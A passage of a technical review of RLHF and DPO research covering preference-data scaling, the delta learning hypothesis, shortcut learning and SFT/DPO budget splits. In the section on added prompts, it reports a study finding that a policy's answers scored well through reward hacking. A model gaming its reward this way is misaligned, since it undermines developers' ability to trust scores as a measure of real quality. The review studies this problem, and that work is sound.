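The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about any others, so we can only expect the others to be of average quality. On average, about $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Even a perfect judge of those could do no better than choose the best one, which gives the term with $\log(1+2pM)$. The overall bound is the lower of the two limits.

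Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large $M$ and $K$, a team can achieve a gain within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling. It can do this by comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which uses all $M$ comparisons, and choosing from the top of the resulting ranking. Noisy labels make the ranking less reliable, but the gain still grows at the same rate.

Doubling the number of comparisons therefore multiplies the gain by $\sqrt{\log 2M/\log M}$, provided $K$ isn't the limiting factor. The table shows the result for this basic version of the law and for a version in which only one answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, which replaces $\log M$ with $\log(M/100)$.

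| Doubling | Increase in the gain, bare law | Increase if 1 answer in 100 is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | 3.0% | 4.9% |

These are percentages of the improvement over the starting model, so a team whose comparisons had raised a quality score by 10 points would gain another 0.3 to 0.7 points. The second doubling adds almost as much improvement as the first but takes ten times as many comparisons. Under the bare law, each additional comparison adds about an eleventh as much at 100,000 comparisons as at 10,000.

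The law also implies that the amount of optimisation, $K$, should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. If $K$ grows more slowly, some of the information in the comparisons goes unused, and if it grows faster, training risks over-optimising. More comparisons therefore allow only slightly more optimisation before quality starts to fall. Ten times as many comparisons justify adding about 2.3 to $K$.

### How well the law fits

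To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human annotators to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts that people had given chatbots. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each trained model then chose among up to 8,192 candidate answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers recorded the highest average quality of the answers it chose at any number of candidates.

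For the smallest reward model with clean labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in quality, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve fit nearly as well for the larger reward models, at 97% to 99%. A second way of using the scores, which reweights the answers as an ideal version of RLHF would, gave almost identical results. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve accounted for 95% to 96% of the variation.

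This is strong evidence that returns fall roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root. A plain $\log M$ curve scored 99.0% for the smallest reward model, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the square root did. The square root fits better for the larger reward models when the labels are clean. However, the two curves differ only a little over this range, and each fit uses only ten points. The choice between them hardly matters for planning the next batch of data, but it would matter a lot for extrapolating to 100 million comparisons.

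The experiment has more serious limitations. A model produced the labels, and human disagreement may be less regular than the noise in the experiment. The researchers selected answers from a fixed pool and never trained a language model on the reward, so the test leaves out problems that arise during reinforcement learning. They also used the 70-billion-parameter model's scores, which served as the ground truth, to decide when to stop optimising. A team without those scores would stop too early or too late and gain less from the same comparisons.

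The comparisons were also all chosen in advance, and every answer came from a single model. Llama 2's developers instead collected new comparisons each week on their latest model's answers. Bai and colleagues similarly gathered 22,000 comparisons over about five weeks from models they kept updating, and crowd workers clearly preferred the resulting models. Comparisons aimed at a model's current mistakes could help more than the law predicts, and Aouad and colleagues list this kind of collection as a topic for future study.

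### More prompts and more answers per prompt

A team can also try to get more out of the comparisons it already has, by running reinforcement learning on more prompts or sampling more answers to each one. This takes more computing time but no new labels. Because it adds no new information about what people prefer, over-optimisation should eventually limit the gains.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested sampling more answers per prompt and training on more prompts, using a model with 9 billion parameters. Most of the benefit from sampling more answers came with the increase from one per prompt to four. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average score over five benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, was 50.7% before reinforcement learning, 53.5% with four answers per prompt and 53.6% with 16. On a test of general chat quality, 16 answers did noticeably worse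 than fewer. Using more prompts also did little. During training on a set of over 200,000 prompts, the reward kept climbing, but scores on reasoning tests rose quickly at the start and then barely moved.

Larger language models also gained less. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter language model to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

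Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model add noise to the training, but allow that the training method may be at fault. One of their results points to the method. Scores rose much more when the reward model picked the best of several answers than when the researchers trained on its rewards with the same number of answers. The reward model could evidently pick out better answers than the language model was learning to write through reinforcement learning, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't fix that.

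In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added 5 million new prompts to an existing set of 1 million. Their smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters, had an overall test score of 37.7 with or without the new prompts. Scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

They then found that on about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the model's answer above a reference answer that was supposed to be correct or the best of several attempts. They read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the reference and had scored well through reward hacking. Reward hacking was more common and more serious among answers with higher scores.

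So they kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, where the model could still improve and reward hacking was rarer. Using these prompts and training on coding and mathematics first raised the overall score to 38.8. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts lowered the score again, and they concluded that good prompts are scarce.

Their other explanation is that the model's answers become less varied during training. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, a reward model easily detects large differences between answers but misses small ones. The language model learns the large differences first, and as its answers grow more alike, fewer large differences remain for it to learn from in later training.

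How long training kept improving test scores depended on the source of the reward. With an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons, scores rose for about 2,100 steps before falling, compared with about 2,800 for a model that checked each answer against a known solution. With automatic checks, such as running the code, scores were still rising when training ended. Collecting more prompts is therefore reasonable for tasks with automatic checks, while improving the reward model is more promising for other tasks.

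In a separate experiment, Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. For the same total number of solutions, the reward models did better with more questions than with more solutions per question. Improvement was close to linear as questions were added, over the range they tested. They advise collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model and a moderate number of good prompts for reinforcement learning.

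## Why can comparisons still help when imitation no longer does?

The Llama 2 team expected comparisons to improve a model beyond what imitation could achieve, because people can recognise better answers than they can write. Comparisons can also help when neither answer in a pair is better than what the model already writes.

### The better of two ordinary answers

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the model's average. If demonstrations are no better than that average, a model that imitates them perfectly gains nothing. Now let the model write two answers and let a perfect judge pick the better one. The winner's expected quality is

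$$\mathbb{E}[\max(q_1, q_2)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56$$

and the loser's is −0.56. A model that learned to write like the winners would improve by 0.56 standard deviations, enough to beat about 71% of its old answers.

Real judges make mistakes. If a judge picks the wrong answer with probability $e$, however large the gap between the two, the gain becomes

$$\frac{1-2e}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

With $e = 0.3$, the gain is about 0.23. This assumption is pessimistic, since judges mostly make mistakes on close pairs, where picking the worse answer makes little difference. If the judge is wrong just as often, but only because of random error in assessing each answer, the gain is about 0.33.

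Next, suppose both answers come from a weaker writer whose average is one standard deviation below the model's. The winner's expected quality is now 0.44 standard deviations below the model's average, so imitating it would make the model worse. But the winner is still, on average, 1.13 standard deviations better than the loser, as before. The pair still shows which direction is better, though training may or may not be able to use that information.

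### The delta learning hypothesis

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that preference tuning on some pairs of answers makes a model better than the preferred answer, even though that answer is no better than the model's own work and SFT on it is useless or harmful. The "delta" is the quality gap between the two answers. Since the hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, a few failures don't refute it.

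The simplest test measured an answer's quality by its number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, averaged 5.9 of these headings per answer before the experiment.

| Training | Sections in the imitated or preferred answer | Sections in the rejected answer | Sections the model wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | none used | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | none used | 4.4 |
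| SFT | 2 | none used | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Imitating answers with three sections reduced the number of sections, while preferring three sections to two raised it to 81. The last two rows rule out the possibility that DPO adds headings regardless of the data. The experiment also shows that preference training can overshoot. The model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading because the pairs favored more sections without setting a limit.

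The second test used ordinary answers from UltraFeedback. Geng and colleagues removed every answer written by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained two Llama models on the rest, and averaged each model's scores on eight benchmarks. SFT on the preferred answers lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average from 57.8 to 54.0 and the 8-billion model's from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the preference pairs raised the original averages to 59.0 and 64.5. A strong model had labelled these weak answers, so the test doesn't remove every source of strong supervision.

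In a third test, 8-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter Llama models answered the same 50,000 prompts. The researchers labelled the larger model's answer as preferred every time without judging the answers, even though the smaller model must sometimes have done better. The larger model's average was 63.9 before training. SFT on its own answers lowered that to 62.7, while DPO raised it from 63.9 to 64.3, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain from DPO is small, but the model made it without seeing any preferred answer that it couldn't already write.

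### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

The most practical test replaced the preference data for Tülu 3. The original recipe used a range of models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, to answer 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score the answers, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but had one small model write all the preferred answers and the next smaller model in its family write all the rejected ones. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

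| Preference data | Preferred writer's average | Student's average after DPO | Preferred writer on GSM8K | Student on GSM8K after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 | – | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 | several models | 84.2 |

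The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The best cheap dataset matched the original, and the same approach matched the original preference data for another open model, OLMo 2 7B.

The averages make the preferred writers look weaker than they were on some tasks. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1% and the student 31.2%, so the student's improvement to 42.6% could have come from better answers. About a third of the student's average gain came from AlpacaEval 2, on which a model judges the answers. The first Qwen row is better evidence for the hypothesis, because that writer was ten points worse than the student on GSM8K and the student still improved by almost four points. The phrase "without a strong teacher" applies only to this stage, because the starting model had already been through SFT on answers from people and GPT-4o.

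Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student's score rose with the quality gap between the paired answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the preferred answers helped until they roughly matched the student's own level, and made little difference beyond that. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more as that model got stronger. But DPO with preferred answers from the 3-billion-parameter model improved this student more than SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model.

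So a team training a student like this one would waste money on the best possible preferred answers. It would do better to make sure the rejected answers are clearly worse.

### Why subtracting two weak teachers can work

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting items into two classes. In this setting a model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of that angle, the accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, so a model with $\alpha = 1$ is always right and one with $\alpha = 0$ does no better than chance.

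Two teachers label the same items, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. On average, each update moves the student toward the better teacher's direction and away from the worse one's. The student starts to improve if

$$(\alpha_w - \alpha_l)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_w - e_l\rangle \;>\; 0$$

Here $\alpha_0$ belongs to the student, $\alpha_w$ to the better teacher and $\alpha_l$ to the worse one. Each $e$ represents a model's errors, the part of its direction unrelated to the correct answer. The first term is the useful signal, which depends on the difference between the teachers, not on how good either one is. The second term is the harm done when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so this term is usually small. With a student at 80% accuracy and teachers at 70% and 60%,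 at least nine out of ten teacher pairs satisfy the condition once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

That guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the two teachers' errors are also unrelated to each other, the student in this example can reach only about 80.2%. If the worse teacher makes more of the same kinds of errors as the better one, most of the errors cancel in the subtraction and the student can reach about 87%. This is a possible reason to take both answers from one model family. In either case, training for too long makes the student worse again, because it keeps learning the errors that remain. The proof uses a simpler loss than DPO's, and a language model is far more complicated than a single direction, so the result explains how the mechanism can work but doesn't predict the gain in practice.

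### The same answers, imitated and compared

In December 2025, Olmo 3's developers reported a direct comparison of imitation and preference training on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from over two million reasoning demonstrations. They trained one copy of the model to imitate answers by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger reasoning model. They trained another copy with DPO to prefer those same answers to answers by Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model from the Qwen3 family.

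| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the preferred writer | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected writer | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After more SFT, on Qwen3-32B's answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

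More imitation lowered the score on all ten benchmarks, while DPO raised it on seven. The preferred answers came from a model far stronger than the student, so the student wasn't learning from weak data. The result is closer to what teams usually face, where good demonstrations have stopped helping but the same answers are still useful when paired with worse ones.

It is less clear why imitation did so much damage. The developers suspect that Qwen3-32B's answers were worse than those the student had already learned from, which came from other strong reasoning models. If so, a model's benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether its answers are worth imitating, since Qwen3-32B scored well above the student.

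A large quality gap on a task didn't guarantee improvement either. Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-0.6B by 25 points on IFEval and by 33 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but DPO lowered the student's scores on both. The gains were mostly in mathematics, code and other kinds of reasoning.

The developers then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, mainly with verifiable rewards, from both the SFT model and the DPO model. On the same ten benchmarks, the SFT model rose from 70.1 to 71.9 and the DPO model from 72.7 to 74.1, so the DPO model gained slightly less but finished higher. The two models' final scores were almost equal on IFEval, which tests a skill that the reinforcement learning targeted directly, but the DPO model stayed 7.5 points ahead on GPQA. DPO had also raised the share of AIME problems the model could solve at least once in up to 32 attempts, so reinforcement learning had more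 correct answers to reinforce. Each final score comes from a single run, and a gap of two points is not large.

Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used the same preference data on a mixture-of-experts model from the chip company AMD, described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*. Such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The team's first DPO run left the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, which had not happened when they used the recipe on an ordinary model.

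The cause was load balancing, a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly across the experts, which the team had set up for the much larger updates of earlier training stages. After DPO, 54% of tokens went to a different first-choice expert with load balancing on, compared with 5% with it off. With it off, DPO raised the average score on 12 benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7. The failure therefore came from the training set-up rather than the comparisons, but a team that had stopped after the first run would have concluded that preference data didn't help. As with Olmo 3, DPO lowered the IFEval score, from 81.5% to 77.1%.

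### When the gap is in the wrong trait

The heading experiment worked because the pairs differed in exactly the trait the researchers were measuring. Answers by two different models differ in many ways, and DPO can learn any of them. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a serious weakness of pairs that always come from the same two models.

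Suppose the preferred writer uses some feature of style, such as bullet points, in a share $p_w$ of its answers, and the rejected writer uses it in a share $p_l$. A program that looks only for bullet points can guess which answer carries the "preferred" label. It is right when only the preferred answer has them, and it has to toss a coin when both answers have them or neither does. Its accuracy is

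$$p_w(1-p_l) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_w p_l + (1-p_w)(1-p_l)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_w - p_l)$$

for a feature that the preferred writer uses more often. If one model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the other 30%, the program is right about 75% of pairs without reading a word. More pairs from the same two models don't dilute this shortcut, because every batch contains it in the same proportion. If many models contribute to both sides, the shortcut weakens.

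To test the effect, Curci and colleagues took the preference data for a small OLMo 2 model, in which many models wrote the answers and another model judged them. They made a second version with Qwen3-4B's answers as the preferred ones and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected ones, then trained six models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on each version. All six improved on average with the judged data. With the Qwen3 data, three got worse and the other three stayed level or gained much less. Pairs of models from other families and of other sizes gave slightly better results than the Qwen3 pair, but still much worse results than the judged data.

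There were clear signs that the models learned shortcuts. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer in 82% of pairs, while the preferred answer was longer in 55% of pairs in the judged data. One OLMo 2 pair still gave poor results even though its answers were almost equal in length. During training, models learned to tell preferred answers from rejected ones about 27% more accurately with data from a single pair of models than with judged data, yet their benchmark scores were lower. On grade-school mathematics, a simple classifier using only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, could tell one pair of models apart perfectly.

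Nobody has yet shown directly, by removing the shortcuts and training again, that they caused the poor results. Curci and colleagues ran a less direct test, drawing answers from nine models, ranked in three tiers by benchmark scores, and always preferring the higher tier. Compared with single pairs, the average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one student, from 0.82 to 2.00 for a second and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third. A fourth didn't improve. These gains were still well below those from judged data, so variety among the models explains only part of the difference.

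The two studies used different students, prompts and pairs of models, so this result does not necessarily contradict the Tülu 3 result. Geng and colleagues succeeded with two students, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that had been through SFT but no further training. The closest match among the newer experiments is a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at the same stage, which gained 4.8 points from judged data and lost 0.1 on average from single pairs. Perhaps larger students pick up more of the quality and less of the style, but no experiment has tested that.

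Judged comparisons improved every student in the newer study, so its negative results count only against a cheap way of labelling pairs, not against comparisons in general. The Olmo 3 developers used both kinds of comparison for their non-reasoning model and found that each added to the benefit of the other.

### Pairs far from what the model writes

In the calculation at the start, the model being trained wrote both answers, so they are on-policy. Most pairs in these experiments are off-policy, meaning other models wrote them. This matters because DPO changes the probability of particular texts. If a model would write an answer once in a billion attempts, making it 150 times more likely has almost no direct effect on what users see. An off-policy pair helps only if the model learns a general habit from it, such as checking its arithmetic. The model can also learn habits like using more headings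 this way.

Off-policy pairs can harm the student when both answers are well above its level. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, training a student to prefer the answers of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made it worse. The probabilities of both answers fell during training. Since the rejected answers were also much better than the student's own, the researchers suspect that DPO was teaching it to avoid good behaviour. Olmo 3 also learned from preferred answers far above its level, but its rejected answers were far below that level.

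On-policy pairs, in which the model being trained writes both answers, avoid several of these problems. The label can't depend on which model wrote which answer, although it can still reflect a judge's preference for long answers. Lowering the probability of the rejected answer also makes the model less likely to write something it currently does write. However, the pairs need a judge and, as with Llama 2, go out of date as the model changes. The two answers may also differ little in quality. If the model writes nearly the same answer every time, the judge has little basis for choosing, and if it almost never produces the right kind of answer, as in a cold start, both candidates will usually be bad.

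It is hard to judge from these studies how much on-policy pairs help. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 0.4 points when its own answers were the preferred ones and 0.6 from the weak UltraFeedback pairs, written entirely by other models. But those datasets also differed in their prompts and labellers. Curci and colleagues tried to rule out a mismatch between data and student by training the OLMo 2 model for which the prompts had been chosen. Mismatched prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the poor results, but the answers in the single pairs still came from other models.

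### The answers outside the pair

DPO also leaves much undecided. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a prompt that has only three possible answers and data with one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second.

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Third answer, in no pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
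| One perfect solution for DPO | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The perfect solution for SFT | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two compared answers change relative to each other. It can therefore reach its minimum when the rejected answer's probability falls to zero, even if the preferred answer has also become less likely. The lost probability then goes to answers that were not part of any comparison. In experiments with small coding models, the average probability of every kind of answer the researchers tracked fell during DPO. They attribute this to a pattern reported in earlier work, in which probability moves to the answer that was already most likely under the model.

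This freedom can be useful or harmful, depending on the task. The model has gone beyond its data if the third answer is a faster program than either of the others, but DPO has undone some of what SFT achieved if that program doesn't work. Yin and colleagues therefore expected DPO after SFT to help when better answers than the preferred one probably exist, and to add little when the preferred answer is already as good as possible.

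Their results partly support this. They trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 500 programming problems. For correctness, where a program that passes every test can't be improved on, adding DPO after SFT helped none of the models and hurt five. The best model solved 27.0% of problems within five attempts after SFT, and 25.8% after SFT and DPO. For efficiency, DPO raised the share of working programs that beat a reference solution in five of the six models. But the share of all problems with an efficient, working solution rose in only four, by less than half a percentage point each, because a faster program counts only if it passes its tests. Adding DPO after SFT changed security by less than a percentage point in either direction.

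### Where imitation still had something to give

DPO adds less when the model is still learning from demonstrations. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve reasoning problems by writing them in formal logic and running a solver program on the result. A teacher model made many attempts at each problem, and the researchers kept the correct, well-constructed ones as demonstrations. For DPO, they paired these with attempts that had failed or had reached the right answer with poor formal support.

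On the full set of 37 benchmarks, SFT raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 85.6% to 96.0%, and DPO then raised it to 97.0%. To test whether the second step needed comparisons, the researchers gave another copy of the SFT model more SFT, using the same amount of computation as DPO. They tested this model and the DPO model on five hard benchmarks with 200 problems each.

| Training | Average accuracy | Problems solved in all four attempts |
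|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 44.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 43.9% |

More SFT made the model as reliable as DPO did. DPO was ahead by 1.2 points in average accuracy, but with 1,000 problems that difference could be chance. Without the extra SFT run, the three-point gain in reliability would have seemed to come entirely from the comparisons. A team that wants to know whether its preference data is worth the money should run the same check, since a DPO stage always adds training as well as comparisons. In the Olmo 3 comparison, by contrast, more SFT had lowered the score.

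Sometimes a comparison adds no information to a demonstration. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Each comparison paired the correct label with the wrong one, and with only two possible labels, "yes is better than no" means the same as "the answer is yes". SFT reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. The researchers ran each setting once, and the 0.18-point gain from adding DPO to SFT, measured on about 40,000 examples, is close to what chance would produce.

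### When judging is easier than writing

All of this evidence concerns DPO on fixed pairs. RLHF instead trains a reward model and uses it to score new answers from the language model. Those answers add no information about what people prefer, so training directly on the pairs should work at least as well.

Swamy and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation in 2025 for why the longer route often works better. On many tasks, a good judge is much simpler than a good writer, so it takes less data to learn. For example, checking a completed Sudoku means looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, while filling one in can take a long search.

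Learning a rule for judging answers could take far less information from annotators than learning the best answers directly. Suppose one of a million possible rules describes what people want. Identifying it takes about 20 bits, so 20 perfectly chosen, noise-free comparisons could be enough. If there are 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible answers each, specifying the best answer to every prompt separately takes about 10,000 bits. A learner that finds the rule first can then search for the best answers without more help from annotators. DPO could in theory reach the same result, but its training doesn't limit it to the policies that a simple rule would produce.

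The argument depends on judging an answer being easier than writing one. In the yes-or-no task given to GPT-2, judging is no easier, because writing the answer and judging it are the same problem. Judging may also be no easier in very complex tasks. Finding a subtle security flaw in a long program can be as hard as writing a safe one, and an annotator who can't find the flaw will choose on other grounds, such as how tidy the code looks.

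The search also has to avoid both cold start and over-optimisation. A simple judge is easier to learn from a few thousand comparisons, but if it is simpler than what people want, the search will find the answers that the judge gets wrong.

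## How should a fixed budget be split between the two?

A team shouldn't necessarily spend its whole budget on comparisons, even though they can keep improving a model after imitation has stopped helping. Two groups have tested different splits by fixing the total number of examples and varying how many were demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues, in *Balancing the Budget*, found that a good split could match a bad one with a quarter of the data. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, found that on most tasks, more than half of the possible splits score within 10% of the best. Both results can hold because scores grow slowly with data, so a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in the amount of data needed.

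### Five splits of the same budget

Raghavendra and colleagues ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs, mainly on the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but also on smaller models from the same families. Each run used SFT first and then DPO, or KTO in some cases. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. At each budget, the researchers allocated 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the examples to SFT and the rest to preference comparisons. For example, a budget of 10,000 with a 25% share for SFT meant 2,500 demonstrations and 7,500 comparisons.

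They trained models for one skill at a time: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions (tested with IFEval) or solving grade-school mathematics problems (tested with GSM8K). For each skill, both kinds of data came from people or both came from models, so differences between human and synthetic data couldn't distort the result. They treated prompts as free and, in the main experiments, assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same.

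With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. As the budget grew, giving a larger share to preference data produced better results. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

The smaller budget bought 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons, while the larger one bought 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. The larger budget bought more of both, yet the model was no better, so comparisons being better value can't fully explain the result. The extra demonstrations must have added almost nothing by then, or have left the model in a state that DPO could improve less.

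In mathematics, some of the advantage of the comparison-heavy split may have come from its use of new problems. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, so 15,000 demonstrations would mean roughly two answers to each, and a second answer to an old problem tends to add less than a new problem does. The comparisons used a separate, larger set of problems.

In mathematics, even the best split scored only modestly higher than SFT alone. This small gain is compatible with a fourfold saving in data in the same experiment.

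### Cold start

Spending the whole budget on preference comparisons, with no demonstrations, worked badly. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on small base models, the models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger models got better at summarisation and instruction following with enough comparisons, but improved little at mathematics.

To test how many demonstrations a model needs before DPO, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 mathematics examples, of which 1,000, 100 or none were demonstrations. Using a tenth of the budget or less for SFT before DPO improved results on tests like GSM8K by 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually as the share of demonstrations rose.

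The researchers then read 50 answers to GSM8K problems and checked each for a correct result, for any step-by-step working, and for the exact layout the instructions required. They didn't check whether the steps were right. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when told to work in steps. After training on 10,000 comparisons, it wrote more working, but it didn't learn the layout and was hardly more accurate. With 1,000 demonstrations followed by 9,000 comparisons, it was much better at following the layout and much more accurate.

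One of their sample problems shows the difference. A pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104.

| Training | Average length of 50 answers, in characters | Answer to the boots problem |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 289 | $200, with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 426 | Clear steps, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 |
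| 10,000 comparisons | 568 | Numbered steps that end by repeating one wrong line |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | 446 | Clear steps and the right answer, $104 |

The training answers averaged 457 characters. The model trained only on comparisons had learned that long, step-by-step answers are preferred, but had not learned how to write them.

DPO's reference model helps explain the failure. If the base model almost never writes out its working, both answers in a pair are very unlikely under it, and DPO discourages the model from moving far from that starting point. Lowering $\beta$, which weakens this restraint, raised mathematics scores slightly. SFT has no such restraint, so a few hundred or a thousand demonstrations can train the model to write out its working routinely. The comparisons can then teach it which working leads to the right result.

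The experiment also favoured the models that began with demonstrations. The answers in the mathematics comparisons came from a Llama 3.1 8B model after SFT on 1,000 mathematics demonstrations, so they were close to what the model that started with the same SFT would write and far from what the base model would write. GPT-4o also scored these answers partly on layout. Comparisons between the base model's own answers might have worked better, but if most of those answers show no steps, annotators would have few good ones to prefer.

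Reinforcement learning has a simpler form of the same problem. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, describe a learner that makes $T$ yes-or-no decisions in a row and earns a reward only if all of them are right. If it gets each one right with probability $P$, the chance of a reward is

$$P^T$$

A learner that guesses at random on a six-step task succeeds 1.6% of the time. If SFT first raises its accuracy on each step to 80%, it succeeds 26% of the time. GRPO can learn from a problem only when the attempts at it include both a success and a failure. With four attempts per problem, SFT raises the share of such problems from 6% to 70%. SFT itself doesn't require a successful attempt, because it corrects each step separately. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect in a real model, OLMo 2 1B, which stalled for less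 time on GSM8K when SFT came first.

Their theory gives a reason not to extend the trend toward larger preference shares too far. It covers how to divide computation, not annotation, among pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning, and the best share for reinforcement learning doesn't always grow with the total. That share also depends on label quality, and is larger when demonstrations are noisier. Even for the theory's learner, which is far simpler than a language model, no single rule covers every budget.

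Experiments in biology also favour a short SFT stage. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models on tasks about DNA, RNA and proteins. Keeping SFT brief and giving more of a fixed training budget to reinforcement learning gave the best balance of performance on familiar and unfamiliar cases. Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came in its first few passes through the data.

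Which stage is worth more also depends on the task. *SPEAR* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared training Qwen3-4B by GRPO with training it by SFT on a stronger model's answers. GRPO scored slightly higher on competition mathematics (71.4% against 70.2%), but SFT scored higher on graduate-level science questions (41.4% against 37.4%).

### The near-optimal region

Wang and colleagues set out to measure how much room for error a team has. Let $r$ be the share of the budget that goes to SFT and $S(r)$ the score that results. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal region is

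$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \Big\{\, r : S(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\max_{r'} S(r') \Big\}$$

Suppose SFT shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% give scores of 50, 70, 68, 64 and 61. The best score is 70, so with a 10% tolerance any score of at least 63 qualifies, and the region runs from 25% to 75%, half of the possible range. With a 5% tolerance the cutoff is 66.5, and the region runs from 25% to 50%, a quarter of the range. With a 2% tolerance only the 25% share qualifies, so the region has zero width.

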